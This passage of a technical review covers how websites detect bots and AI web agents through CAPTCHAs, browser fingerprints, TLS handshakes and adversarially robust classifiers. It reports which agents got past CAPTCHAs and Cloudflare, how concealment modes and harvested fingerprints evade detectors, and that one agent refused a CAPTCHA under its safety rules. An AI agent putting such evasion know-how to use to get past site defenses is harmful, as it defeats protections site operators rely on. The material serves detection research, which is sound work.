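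Prosopo's low number reflects failures by the other agents, but not necessarily detection. Claude for Chrome refused to solve the CAPTCHA in 20 attempts because of its safety rules, and the researchers counted these refusals as blocks. Browser Use sometimes found the right button but failed to click it. An agent that didn't refuse, or that clicked more accurately, might have passed.

Agents on the laptops also got past Cloudflare's free tools easily. Bot Fight Mode blocked only traffic from known data centers, and the laptops used university IP addresses, so even the simple download programs got through. Like Wang and colleagues, the researchers didn't test the trained model behind Cloudflare's bot scores.

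### When hiding makes a bot easier to find

Crawl4AI and Browser Use both offer modes meant to conceal automation. reCAPTCHA v3 let through all five of their ordinary configurations but none of the four that used these modes.

With Crawl4AI, contradictions are a likely cause. The agent put an older browser version in its user-agent string, but a newer browser feature that also reports the version still gave the real one. One of its concealment modes also reported a permission setting that doesn't exist in the web standard, and named other websites as the pages it had supposedly come from. Fayolle and colleagues think these changes made the browser look less genuine than if the agent had left it alone.

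Browser Use is weaker evidence for this explanation. Its concealed mode connected from data-center addresses that Google and Cloudflare had already blacklisted, while its ordinary cloud mode used home connections. The researchers found no notable difference between the browser properties of the two modes, so the addresses probably caused the blocks.

The results suggest that careless concealment can be worse than none, but concealment didn't always backfire. Cloudflare's free tools blocked the ordinary version of Crawl4AI but admitted both concealed versions, one of which also passed the Cloudflare combination.

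### How well browser properties identify agents

Fayolle and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognize each tool, leaving out the download programs because they don't run scripts. A random forest using only browser properties was 93.1% accurate. It confused only Browser Use's concealed and ordinary cloud modes with each other, which doesn't matter to a site that only needs to detect bots. Adding IP addresses and TLS fingerprints raised accuracy to 99.3%.

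Browser properties worked less well in the study by Wang and colleagues, where three agents looked identical on the same Mac. Fayolle and colleagues probably did better in part because they collected more kinds of property. Permission settings, such as whether a page may send notifications, were useful for every tool in their study. Agents start their browsers with different permissions, even on the same computer.

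But the data contained only 40 human visits, which the researchers made themselves on the same two Linux laptops that ran the local agents. Even if the classifier labeled all 40 correctly, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 7%. The random split also put visits from the same machines into both the training and test sets. The results show that these tools differed from each other and from two people's browsers, but not that a classifier could distinguish the tools from the millions of browsers on the web.

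### Browsers with nothing to contradict

A consistency check detects false properties, but a web agent in a person's own browser doesn't need to report any, because its screen, fonts and time zone are real. Most of the agents that Wang and colleagues ran on their own computers reported those computers' properties. The exception was Skyvern, which reported the same altered screen size and time zone on a Mac and on a Linux computer.

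None of the 56 students in that study had the same fingerprint as an agent, but they used their own computers. Wang and colleagues warn that such matches may well occur in practice. If a student installed one of these agents, the two could have the same fingerprint, and a site that blocked the agent by its fingerprint would also block the student.

A bot's false properties can also be consistent with one another. One of the 20 services in *FP-Inconsistent* got 97% of its requests past each detector. With the new rules, about 92% still evaded DataDome and 93% evaded BotD, so the rules evidently found few contradictions in this small sample of 382 requests. Operators don't have to invent a consistent fingerprint. Vastel reports in *Fingerprint harvesting in the bot ecosystem* that some services collect complete ones from real browsers for bots to reuse. A detector can then catch the bot only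 through other evidence, such as its behavior or its network connection.

Venugopalan and colleagues expect bot operators to keep having trouble faking a consistent set of browser properties, because the properties are related in many subtle ways that are hard to anticipate. This seems right for bots that pretend to be a different device, but it doesn't apply to bots that use a real device and report it truthfully.

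### Rules that go out of date

Consistency rules describe the devices and browsers that existed when someone wrote them. If Apple releases an iPhone with a new screen resolution, a rule that accepts only the 12 earlier resolutions will flag everyone who buys it. A browser update can cause the same problem by changing which properties a script can read.

Site operators don't seem to be very careful about removing old checks. Gundelach and colleagues found that scripts still looked for two discontinued automation tools, PhantomJS on 32% of sites and NightmareJS on 31%. These checks do little harm, since people's browsers don't contain traces of either tool. An outdated rule about screen sizes would do more harm because it would flag real visitors.

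Bots also change. ChatGPT Agent produced several different fingerprints while Wang and colleagues were studying it, and Fayolle and colleagues saw several tools change within four months. A site can repeat the counting method on new traffic, but it needs new visits that it knows are automated. Venugopalan and colleagues tested their rules only on traffic from the same three months, so their results don't show how quickly the rules become less effective.

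### People who alter their fingerprints for privacy

Some people use privacy tools that change browser properties to make tracking harder, but a tool that changes only some properties can make its users easier to track. *The Effectiveness of Privacy Enhancing Technologies against Fingerprinting* (2018) reports that Tor Browser left only one of the tested properties unmasked, while every other tool left at least 12. Brave, another privacy browser, identified itself as Chrome, but in a way that could distinguish its users from other Chrome users.

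A consistency check can wrongly flag a person with such a browser as a bot. Venugopalan and colleagues measured this with 300 requests from a Mac, a Linux computer, an iPad and an Android phone.

| Browser or extension | Flagged by the consistency rules | Flagged by DataDome | Flagged by BotD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safari, uBlock Origin, Adblock Plus | None | Not reported | Not reported |
| Brave | Some, for contradictions across visits | 41% | None |
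| Tor Browser | All | All | None |

Safari and the two extensions caused no problems because they block tracking requests instead of altering browser properties. Tor sends its users' traffic through other computers, often in other countries, so the location of the IP address didn't match the browser's time zone.

Brave reported plausible numbers for processor cores and memory, so each visit was consistent on its own. But the numbers changed between visits while the cookie stayed the same, which is what the checks across visits are meant to detect. The researchers consider this rare because it happens only when someone turns on Brave's fingerprint protection and keeps cookies. That seems like an ordinary way to use a privacy browser, though, and they don't report how many requests the rules flagged.

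DataDome started to flag Brave after about ten requests from each device, so it may have reacted partly to the repeated visits, not just the browser. A comparison with Safari under the same conditions would have helped to settle this. If the 41% applies to normal use and 1% of people use Brave, these users alone would give DataDome a false-positive rate of 0.41%, compared with the 0.01% the company advertised.

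A privacy tool can make two visits harder to link by changing a single property, but a bot that pretends to be another device has to make all its properties consistent. Venugopalan and colleagues conclude that sites can detect bots without penalizing most people who protect their privacy. Their results support this for ad blockers and Safari, but much less for Brave and not at all for Tor.

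## TLS fingerprints and what they can prove

A browser has to open an encrypted connection to a site before the page's scripts can read any browser properties. The first message of that connection differs from program to program, and the server can record it even if the visitor runs no scripts, so it provides evidence about simple download programs as well as browsers.

### The opening message

Websites encrypt their traffic with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the "https" in web addresses. The client, the program opening the connection, first sends a message called the Client Hello. It lists the TLS versions the client supports, its cipher suites (sets of encryption methods) and its extensions, which are optional features such as resuming an earlier session. The server replies with its choices from these lists, and the two sides then work out the encryption keys. The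 Client Hello normally travels unencrypted because there are no keys yet.

Few programmers write these lists themselves. They use a TLS library, and each library has its own list. Chrome uses BoringSSL, Firefox uses NSS, and many scripts use OpenSSL. On ordinary connections, Fayolle and colleagues recorded 15 cipher suites from Chrome, 17 from Firefox and 75 from the download program wget.

### From JA3 to JA4

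JA3, which a team at the software company Salesforce released in 2017, turns the Client Hello into a short code. As Althouse, in *TLS Fingerprinting with JA3 and JA3S*, explains, it takes the TLS version, the ciphers, the extensions and two fields about elliptic curves, and writes out their numbers in the order they arrived. One of his examples is

`769,4-5-10-9-100-98-3-6-19-18-99,,,`

Here 769 stands for TLS 1.0, an old version, and the last three fields are empty because the client sent no extensions. JA3 then applies a hash function, which converts the text into a 32-character code. The code is always the same for the same text but changes completely if the text changes at all.

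This became a problem when browsers stopped using a fixed order. In November 2022, Adrian (2022), in *Intent to Ship*, announced that Chrome would shuffle its extensions. The stated aim was to keep servers from depending on a fixed order, which could make later changes to Chrome difficult. Foote, Kumar and Woodson, in *Examining Chrome's TLS ClientHello Permutation*, saw the effect on the network of their employer, Fastly, from January 20, 2023. With about 15 extensions to shuffle, the number of possible orders is

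$$15! \approx 1.3 \times 10^{12}$$

so practically every connection from Chrome produced a new JA3 code. By the end of February, Firefox's library had begun shuffling too, according to Catanzaro (2023), in *ClientHello extension permutation*.

JA4, which Althouse's company FoxIO released in 2023, sorts the ciphers and extensions before hashing them. If a client sends extensions 43, 10 and 5 on one connection and 5, 43 and 10 on the next, JA3 produces two codes. JA4 sorts both lists into 5, 10, 43, so it produces only one. According to Cloudflare's *Advancing Threat Intelligence*, JA4 also covers QUIC, a newer way of carrying web traffic that JA3 handled poorly.

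A JA4 code has three parts. Peakhour, a security company, breaks down FoxIO's standard example, `t13d1516h2_8daaf6152771_e5627efa2ab1`:

| Piece | Meaning |
|---|---|
| t | The connection uses TCP, the traditional transport protocol (QUIC would be q) |
| 13 | TLS version 1.3 |
| d | The client names the site it wants to reach |
| 15 | Number of cipher suites |
| 16 | Number of extensions |
| h2 | The client proposes HTTP/2 for the web traffic itself |
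| 8daaf6152771 | Shortened hash of the sorted cipher suites |
| e5627efa2ab1 | Shortened hash of the sorted extensions, plus the signature methods |

Because the three parts of a JA4 code are separate, a change to one leaves the others intact. APNIC's *JA4+ network fingerprinting* (2023) describes an internet scanner that constantly changed the one cipher it offered. These changes produced a huge number of JA3 codes but altered only the middle part of the scanner's JA4 code, so analysts could track it by the other two.

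Cassar, writing for Peakhour, points out that sorting also discards evidence. A visitor that claims to be a current version of Chrome but sends its extensions in the same order every time is suspicious, and JA4 hides the repeated order.

Even with sorting, one browser can have several codes. A browser that resumes an earlier session adds an extension, which changes the extension count and the last part of the code. A QUIC connection also has a different code from a TCP one. APNIC lists four codes for a single version of Chrome. Updates add more codes. The two versions of Firefox that Fayolle and colleagues used had different codes because the newer one supported one more extension.

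### What follows from a match

A TLS fingerprint identifies the software that opened the connection, or often just the library it uses, but not who or what is operating that software. Althouse compares a JA3 fingerprint to a user-agent string, because different programs can have the same one. In Fayolle and colleagues' data, for example, the download program cURL had the same JA4 code as a Python script that the web agent OpenClaw sometimes used instead of its browser.

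The fingerprint is most useful when it contradicts the user-agent string. If a visitor claims to be Chrome but its Client Hello comes from a Python library, the claim is almost certainly false. Changing the user-agent string or IP address doesn't help the bot, because neither affects the handshake. Kang and colleagues cite earlier research that used this check to expose large numbers of simple scripts posing as browsers.

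Some contradictions have an innocent explanation, though. When Fayolle's group sent cURL and wget to a site behind Cloudflare, their server recorded Cloudflare's handshake, because Cloudflare had opened the connection for the programs. Some companies' security systems do the same for employees' browsers, so a site could mistake those employees for bots.

A fingerprint that matches a real browser proves much less. Suppose a site gets 900 visits from people, 540 of them in Chrome, and 100 from bots. Half of the bots are scripts with their own TLS libraries, and the other half drive a real copy of Chrome. The site can pick out the 50 scripts. Of the remaining visits, 590 have a Chrome handshake, and 50 of those, or 8.5%, are from bots. Bots made 10% of all visits, so a genuine Chrome handshake is hardly any evidence that the visitor is a person.

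### A classifier trained on a fingerprint database

In *When Handshakes Tell the Truth*, Jarad and Bıçakcı (2026) trained detectors on JA4DB, a community database of JA4 codes and the software that produced them. After removing well-known crawlers such as Googlebot, they labeled each record a "bad bot" if its application name contained "bot" and benign otherwise. They trained two kinds of gradient-boosted trees on 80% of the records and tested them on the rest.

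The slightly better model, built with CatBoost, reached an AUC of 0.998. It made 537 errors on 39,080 test records:

| Actual label | Labeled benign by the model | Labeled a bot by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 28,701 | 336 |
| Bot | 201 | 9,842 |

The model had a detection rate of 98.0% and a false-positive rate of 1.2% on test records, about a quarter of which were bots. If the same rates held on a site where bots make 1% of visits, fewer than half of the model's flags would be correct. The rates may not hold, because the test measured database records rather than visits. Each record has an observation count, so the 336 false positives could represent a few people or a great many.

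The labels are a bigger problem, because they count software as a bot only if its name contains "bot". Such software generally isn't hiding, and a site could find it by searching for the word. A scraper or a piece of malware with any other name is labeled benign. The model therefore learned to separate software called a bot from other software, not automated visits from human ones.

The paper also lists the application name among the model's inputs. Since the label is derived from that name, a model that had it could have predicted the label from the name alone. The model still made errors, and the paper names parts of the JA4 code as the most influential inputs in the other, nearly identical model. Both facts suggest that this didn't happen, or not fully. But the paper never says that the researchers removed the name before training, so the label could still have leaked. The operating system,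 another input of moderate importance, comes from the database's descriptions of the software, so the score doesn't measure the handshake alone.

Identical fingerprints may also have ended up in both the training and test sets. The researchers split the records at random and don't mention removing duplicates. A model could then score well by memorizing which fingerprints belonged to bots, without learning anything that would help with new software. The researchers could have tested this by keeping all records with the same fingerprint in the same set.

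A smaller discrepancy probably doesn't affect the results. The stated numbers of benign records, bad bots and good bots add up to 3,425 more than the stated total. The size of the test set fits the total, so the benign count is probably wrong.

Jarad and Bıçakcı rate TLS fingerprinting highly against ordinary scripts and against bots that change only their user-agent string or address. They rate its protection as low or none against a bot that drives a real browser, because the handshake is identical to a person's. For bots that imitate a browser's handshake, their summary table lists the protection as medium, but the text describes the method as ineffective. They left adversarial testing to future work, so they have no measurements to support their conclusion that attackers struggle to fake these features.

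### Web agents and their handshakes

Most web agents drive a real browser. On their honey sites, Fayolle and colleagues recorded 1,358 Client Hello messages from people, download programs, automation frameworks and agents, and found 21 distinct JA4 codes. They scored each tool's most common code using the same measure as for browser properties, which is 1 if a value always appears for one tool and never for the others.

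| Visitor | Number of codes | Share of connections with the most common code | Score of that code |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in Chrome | 3 | 45% | 0.38 |
| Claude for Chrome | 3 | 60% | 0.53 |
| OpenClaw's browser | 2 | 59% | 0.52 |
| Browser Use on a laptop | 3 | 56% | 0.49 |
| Crawl4AI | 3 | 76% | 0.63 |
| Skyvern (cloud) | 2 | 52% | 0.45 |
| Browser Use in the cloud | 2 | 98% | 0.89 |
| ChatGPT Agent (cloud) | 1 | 100% | 1.00 |

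Every code that the four laptop agents' browsers produced also appeared in the researchers' own Chrome visits. Their scores are still well above zero because a code scores zero only if all visits by the other tools show it too. The scores also depend on how often each agent used each code. Crawl4AI, for instance, made more TCP connections than the other three. A site can't measure such proportions from a single connection. The concealment modes of Crawl4AI and Browser Use made little difference to the handshake.

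The cloud agents were easier to recognize because each ran on uniform machines. ChatGPT Agent had a code of its own, with 28 cipher suites and only 12 extensions. No other tool in the study produced the main code of Browser Use's cloud browsers either, but APNIC had listed that code as one of Chrome's in 2023, so a site that blocked it might block people with older copies of Chrome. Checking the code against the user-agent string would be safer, because these cloud browsers identified themselves as Chrome 144, and none of the copies of Chrome 144 on the researchers' laptops produced it. Those laptops all ran Linux, however, so the check would need testing on other systems.

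A classifier given only the JA4 code identified the right tool 45.4% of the time. Given only the IP address and network provider, it was right 59.6% of the time, and given all three, 80.6%. With all three, it separated the cloud agents perfectly but still confused the local ones, which ran on the researchers' laptops and network.

### Telling agents apart by their network traits

Kang and colleagues collected more detail than a JA4 code contains. Their 36 TLS features included the order of the ciphers and the settings a browser uses to open an HTTP/2 connection. They took a second set of features from the HTTP headers, the lines of text that accompany each request. They trained a classifier on one set at a time to recognize six agents, three conventional crawlers, and people.

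| Visitor | F1 with TLS features | F1 with HTTP headers |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three crawlers | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Browser Use | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Skyvern | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| People | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| AutoGen | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| Claude | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| ChatGPT | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Gemini | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The crawlers don't use a browser, so their TLS handshakes immediately revealed them as bots. The classifier never identified Gemini correctly. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini had almost the same network traits, and the researchers suggest that the three may share infrastructure. A simpler possibility is that the researchers ran all three in the same kind of browser. Confusing the three matters little for a site that only needs to tell bots from people.

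The clearest difference in the TLS data was the order of the ciphers. Browser Use and Skyvern put one cipher first, and the other four agents nearly always put another first. But Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based, chooses between these orders depending on whether the computer has hardware support for a particular encryption method. The researchers conclude that the order probably reflects the machine each agent ran on. A person with the same kind of machine would presumably have the same order. JA4 would miss this difference because it sorts the ciphers.

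The high score for people has a similar explanation. To protect the privacy of the 30 participants, the researchers had them all use the team's laptop, so the classifier could recognize people by that laptop's handshake. When the researchers removed features that might reveal the source of the data, the TLS score for people fell from 0.97 to 0.84. Even the lower figure comes from a single computer, so it is weak evidence of how often the classifier would flag people on a live site.

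Some agents also sent part of their traffic through other software. About 13% of Skyvern's connections had a trait that the researchers attribute to a separate program, and 3.4% of AutoGen's probably came from a simple TLS library. A site could catch an agent by these connections even if its main browser looks ordinary.

The headers contained more obvious signs of automation. All requests from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT identified the browser as headless. AutoGen usually named different browsers in different headers. In 89% of Browser Use's requests, the headers describing the request's purpose formed a combination that the researchers say no real browser would send. Skyvern's headers were the closest to those of a person's browser.

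One header result looks like an error. Nearly every page request from every agent had its headers in a different order, which the researchers interpret as the agent rearranging them to suit its task. But the browser writes the headers without input from the language model. The researchers' server was written in Go, whose standard web library doesn't preserve header order, so their own logging may have scrambled the order.

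Over whole sessions, TLS features were the weakest of the four kinds the researchers tested, with an average F1 of 0.74, compared with 1.00 for behavioral features. But in the first few requests, TLS and header features identified visitors better than behavioral features did. With all features combined, the average F1 passed 0.6 after three requests. A site could use the detector's early estimate to decide which visitors to watch more closely.

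Kang and colleagues argue that TLS traits would be the hardest for an attacker to change, but neither they nor Jarad and Bıçakcı tested an attacker who tried. Most of the work also falls on whoever first writes software to change them, and Jarad and Bıçakcı report that such software already exists. An operator who runs a bot through a real browser doesn't have to change the handshake.

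## Training detectors to withstand imitation

A bot that drives a real browser can have a genuine TLS handshake and truthful browser properties, so a site may have to detect it by its behavior alone. Behavioral detectors have often recognized the kinds of imitation they were trained on but done much worse on others. Developers can prepare detectors for unfamiliar bots in several ways, but researchers have tested only some of these on bot detectors. The rest of the evidence comes from classifiers for spam, fraud and network attacks, where attackers also adapt to avoid detection.

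### Training on synthetic bots

The simplest method is to make the bots in advance. The builder writes or trains a generator, uses it to produce thousands of artificial movements or sessions, labels them as bots, and trains the detector on them together with recordings of people. This takes little work, and the labels are certain. Researchers have tested the method on bot detectors many times, and it works very well against generators the detector was trained on, as in *BeCAPTCHA-Mouse*.

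But the detector learns about bots only what the builder put into the generator. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* shows how much guesswork building a generator can involve. Of its simulated bots, 35% produced no mouse, keyboard or scroll events, another 35% were crude scripts, and only 30% resembled people. The researchers gave this last group feature values that were mostly between those of people and crude scripts. Real agents combined the features in other ways, which helps explain why three of the four two-class detectors let so many through.

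Training on generators that work in different ways helps more than adding sessions from the same generator, which doesn't fix the problem. A builder can estimate how well the detector will detect new bots by leaving one generator out of the training data and testing on it.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training updates the imitations as the detector learns, unlike training against a fixed generator. For each bot visit in a labeled batch, the builder searches for the permitted change to the visit's features that makes the current model most wrong. The builder then adjusts the model to label the changed visits correctly, and repeats the search on the next batch against the adjusted model.

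Let $z$ be the list of features for a visit, $y$ its true label, $\theta$ the model's adjustable numbers and $L$ the loss, which measures how wrong the model's output is. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, give the standard form of the problem, which in this notation is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(z,y)}\Bigl[\,\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, z+\delta,\, y)\Bigr]$$

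In the inner maximum, the attacker searches for the worst change $\delta$ within the permitted set $S$. In the outer minimum, the defender chooses the model that does best against such changes, averaged over the training data. Training a neural network this way takes roughly eight to ten times as much computation as normal training. Adversarial retraining, a version that needs less computation, generates the altered examples once, adds them to the data and trains the model again.

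For a bot detector, $S$ should contain only changes that a real client can produce. For example, if a bot lengthens the average of 29 gaps between keystrokes by 50 milliseconds, the total typing time grows by 1.45 seconds, so the search can't raise the average without also raising the total. The builder should also leave the human visits unaltered, because people don't disguise themselves as bots.

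Impossible examples are much easier to make than realistic ones. In tests by Dyrmishi and colleagues, realistic attacks took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long per example as impossible ones. The researchers therefore asked whether training a model on impossible examples would protect it against realistic attacks, and found that this depended on the task.

- On botnet traffic, it did. (A botnet is a group of hijacked computers, and the classifier looks for their network traffic, not for automated visits to a website.) On one dataset, the untrained defense caught none of the disguised traffic. After training on either impossible or realistic examples, it caught all of it.
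- On text, it helped a little. The realistic attack replaced words with synonyms, and a classifier of film reviews labeled only 5.5% of the altered reviews correctly. Training on misspelled words raised this to 9.3%, and training on synonyms to 17.7%. Four times as many misspelled examples brought no further gain.
- On malware, it brought little or no benefit.

The difference seems to arise because the impossible examples altered the features in nearly the same direction as the realistic ones on botnet traffic, but not on malware. The 100% score on botnet traffic was measured only on disguised botnet traffic, so a detector that flagged everything would score the same. The AUC hardly changed on that dataset, but it doesn't measure how much innocent traffic the hardened detector flags at the threshold in use.

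In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) found that restricting attacks to possible records also changes how vulnerable a model appears. They attacked models that judge financial records, where some fields must agree with each other (a loan's monthly installment follows from its amount, interest rate and length). On one loan dataset, they first let the attack change anything and then discarded the impossible records, which left an average of 3.7 successful attacks. When they instead corrected the record at every step of the search and let the attack change only fields that a borrower controls, an average of 2,832.3 attacks succeeded. The unrestricted search had mostly produced records that broke the rules, so filtering its results made the model look almost invulnerable.

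On a dataset of online payments, the correction step increased the number of possible attacks, but limiting the attack to fields the fraudster controls brought that number back down. A bot detector should likewise benefit from features that the bot's operator can't easily change.

Adversarial training was the strongest defense that Zeng and colleagues tried. Trimming extreme values from the model's input, a much simpler defense, was unreliable, probably because a good imitation has no extreme values to trim. But they applied adversarial training only to neural networks, and many bot detectors use boosted trees.

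### Why trees need a different method

Boosted trees can be very fragile. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) attacked a CatBoost model that recognizes network intrusions from four features. The strongest attack reduced the model's accuracy on 1,000 records from 99.3% to 11.3%, while keeping integer values as integers and giving each record exactly one valid protocol and connection state.

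That figure includes harmless records altered to look like attacks, which no intruder would want. In a second run, which is closer to evasion, 737 malicious records were altered to look harmless, and 84.5% of them passed. Even this may be too high, because the rules checked each feature separately, without checking whether the protocol, connection state and byte count could occur together.

Adversarial training suits tree-based models poorly. The usual fast search for adversarial examples follows the slope of the loss, but a tree's output changes in steps, so there is no slope to follow. An exact search exists, but it can take up to an hour to find one example. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) points out a further problem with boosting. Because boosting never revises earlier trees, altered examples that appear late in training can improve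 only the later ones, and the weak early trees stay in the model.

### Robust decision trees

Chen, Zhang and colleagues build resistance to imitation into each split of a decision tree. Suppose a detector uses a single feature, such as the number of small corrections in a mouse movement, and flags visits with low values. Three people score 12, 14 and 16, and three bots score 2, 4 and 9. Ordinary training sets the threshold at 10.5, halfway between the lowest-scoring person and the highest-scoring bot, and classifies all six correctly.

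Suppose a bot can add up to 2 to its value. The bot at 9 reaches 11 and passes. A threshold of 11.5 catches it and still accepts every person, so it makes no errors whether or not the bot raises its value. If bots can add 4, the same bot reaches 13, above the person at 12, so any threshold will miss that bot or flag that person.

| Threshold | Errors, bots unchanged | Errors, bots can add 2 | Errors, bots can add 4 |
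|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 11.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 13.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In general, ordinary training picks the feature $j$ and threshold $c$ that separate the two groups best, according to some quality score $Q$. Robust training picks the pair with the best quality after the attacker has done the most damage:

$$(j^*, c^*) = \arg\max_{j,\,c}\; \min_{z'}\; Q(j, c, z')$$

Here $z'$ stands for any version of the training data in which no feature has moved by more than a limit $\varepsilon$. Only visits within $\varepsilon$ of the threshold can cross it, and the paper calls these the ambiguity set. If the set has 20 visits, there are $2^{20}$, or about a million, ways to place them on the two sides, and the computer would have to check them all for every possible threshold. For boosted trees, the method checks only four: no visits cross, all end up on the left, all end up on the right,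 or all swap sides. It uses the worst of the four as its estimate.

The real algorithm is cruder than the example because it tries only thresholds halfway between neighboring training values. With these six visits, it would never try 11.5. Its advantage comes from choosing features and thresholds with few visits nearby, so an attacker has to change a visit more to cross the threshold.

The researchers tested boosted trees on 11 datasets, none of them about bots. On a dataset of spam web pages, an attacker needed changes about twice as large to fool the robust model, but its accuracy on unaltered pages was slightly lower (98.3% instead of 99.2%). On handwritten digits, the necessary change grew fivefold with no loss of accuracy. On a genetic dataset, accuracy fell from 96.5% to 88.0%, and the necessary change grew by only 16% to 59%, depending on the attack. The trade-off between accuracy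 and robustness varied so much across datasets that these results can't be used to predict it for mouse movements.

Researchers have since refined the idea. *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021) describes one successor, TREANT, which lets the builder write rules for what an attacker can do but trains more slowly. *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) introduced another, GROOT, which has a setting for trading accuracy on ordinary users against robustness to attackers, because attackers are usually only a fraction of the cases.

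### Counting the attacker's costs

The 2019 method lets every value move equally far in both directions, so it would also guard against people who try to look like bots. Even with a limit of 2, the person at 12 in the example could fall to 10 while the bot at 9 rises to 11, and every threshold would allow some errors.

*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019, a group led by a different Chen) gives each feature its own limits. A value $z_j$ may move between $z_j - l_j$ and $z_j + h_j$, with narrow limits where a change would be costly to the attacker. Training then works much as before, with a better search for the worst arrangement. The builder has to judge the costs, which may be money, lost function or the risk of attracting attention.

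One test of this approach used 25 features to detect links posted by spammers on Twitter. A spammer can easily post fewer tweets, but posting many more makes the account conspicuous. The distance between the servers that a link passes through is hard to reduce, because spammers often rely on hijacked machines and can't choose where those machines are.

To measure the result, the researchers gave the attacker full access to the model and had it find the cheapest successful change $\tilde z$, where the total cost is

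$$\sum_j w_j\,\lvert \tilde z_j - z_j\rvert$$

and the weight $w_j$ depends on the feature and on the direction of the change. This attacker knew how the defense ranked the costs and could plan around it.

| Training method | Accuracy | False-positive rate | Cost of evasion, compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.9% | 1 |
| Cost-aware, narrow limits | 98.2% | 2.1% | 9.9 times |
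| Cost-aware, wider limits | 96.5% | 4.1% | 10.6 times |
| Equal limits (2019 method), narrow | 96.6% | 5.5% | 8.0 times |
| Equal limits, medium | 94.5% | 7.3% | 13.3 times |
| Equal limits, wide | 91.9% | 12.0% | 15.6 times |

The paper's main result is a 10.6-fold increase in the cost of evasion, but the version with narrower limits seems to offer a better tradeoff because it raises that cost almost as much with half the false alarms. The 2019 method can raise the cost further, but only by flagging at least one in 14 harmless links.

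Even a false-positive rate of 2.1% would be hard for a website to accept. If 99,000 of 100,000 visitors are people, the detector would wrongly flag about 2,000 of them, compared with about 900 for the ordinary model. The burden on a bot operator would also be different. Changing a user-agent string is free, slower browsing reduces output, and new home network addresses cost money. A builder could rank bot features by how much changing them burdens the operator, but the Twitter experiment can't show how well that ranking would work. The experiment also altered lists of features, not real accounts.

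### Training on people only

An anomaly detector trains only on human visits. It learns which combinations of features are common and flags visits that don't fit, so in principle it could catch a kind of bot that nobody has seen before. Two standard types are the isolation forest, which rates a visit as more unusual if fewer random cuts are needed to separate it from the others, and the one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the human data.

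In tests, detectors trained only on human mouse movements or human typing did little or no better than guessing against the imitations used, because people vary so much that an imitation only has to fall somewhere within a wide normal range. A bot that always made the most average human movement would look more normal than nearly all real people. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* accounts for this by testing anomaly detectors with a measure that also counts cases where generated traces look more typical than human ones.

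Tightening the boundary lets fewer bots through but wrongly flags more people. Suppose a detector flags anyone who is among the most unusual 1% on any of 50 independent features. It would flag $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%, of all people. Real anomaly detectors do better because they weigh the features together, but they still tend to flag people with rare devices, privacy tools or disabilities. An anomaly score therefore seems more useful for choosing which visits to examine further than for blocking visits.

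### Limiting how a feature can affect the score

Some evasions work by adding something harmless. Malware authors can insert unneeded software libraries so that a program looks more like an ordinary one. A monotonic classifier prevents this by never letting an increase in certain features make a case look safer. If two visits are identical except that $z_j \le z'_j$ for such a feature, the bot score has to satisfy

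$$g(z) \le g(z')$$

Suppose a scraper opens 12 obscure pages and three popular ones. A detector that uses the share of obscure pages calculates 80%. The scraper can reduce this to 40% by opening 15 more popular pages. If the detector uses the number of obscure pages instead, and its score can only rise with that number, the extra pages don't lower the score.

However, an attacker may also be able to lower the feature. Chen, Wang and colleagues note that monotonic classifiers assume a feature is much harder to decrease than to increase, whereas their own method accounts for the difficulty of both. The published work they cite on monotonic classifiers concerns malware. Many behavioral features also don't suit a score that can move in only one direction as the feature increases. Typing, for example, can be suspicious because it is too fast or too slow, or too regular or too irregular, so such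 a score would lose useful evidence.

*Non-Intrusive Graph-Based Bot Detection for E-Commerce Using Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2026) tests a related approach on an actual bot detector. Its model links each session to the pages it opened and uses these links along with the session's own features. The researchers then simulated bots that masked themselves, for instance by visiting a few popular pages. A neural network that used only the session's own features got worse quickly. The graph model held up much better when the bots changed one to three page visits per session. The researchers call these changes lightweight adaptations, so the advantage may not last against a bot that searches for the visits that best fool the graph model.

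### Secret and changing features

A site can also try to keep attackers from learning what to imitate. It can hide the model, disguise the script that collects the features, or change which features it uses from one visit to the next.

Hiding a detector's model can delay attackers, but it doesn't remove the model's weaknesses. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested two attacks on their ordinary boosted trees. One used the whole model to find the smallest change that would fool it, while the other used only the labels the model returned for submitted examples. On the five datasets where both attacks finished, the second also succeeded every time, with changes 1.07 to 2.6 times as large as the first's. The attack that got 84.5% of malicious records past the CatBoost model also worked without access to the model's internals, although the attacker knew the features and their usual values.

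Changing which features a detector checks can let through bots that the full set would catch. Suppose a detector has 20 features, a bot imitates 15 of them perfectly, and the detector flags any mismatch. If the detector checks all 20, it always catches the bot. If it picks five at random for each visit, the bot gets through whenever all five are among the 15, which happens 19% of the time. However, the random selection makes it harder for the bot's operator to find out which features are wrong. Once the operator has matched all 20, the bot gets through whichever features the detector picks.

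Secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking a detector. The security company cside's *catching bots by how they move* gives results for the company's mouse-movement model but doesn't explain how the model makes decisions. It reports that the model flags almost no people and 86% to 100% of movements from seven generators, including learned ones and ones that optimize paths to beat the model. These would be excellent results, but readers can't tell how thoroughly the paths were optimized.

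### Five rounds against SigmaDrift

*Kinematic Features Are All You Need* (2026), from Voidware Studios, is the most direct published test of retraining on mouse movements. Its detector uses 17 features of a movement, in four families: how well the timing follows Fitts's law, the number and shape of the corrective submovements, the smoothness of the motion, and the geometry of the path. The human data comes from two public datasets and covers 43,216 movements by 29 people.

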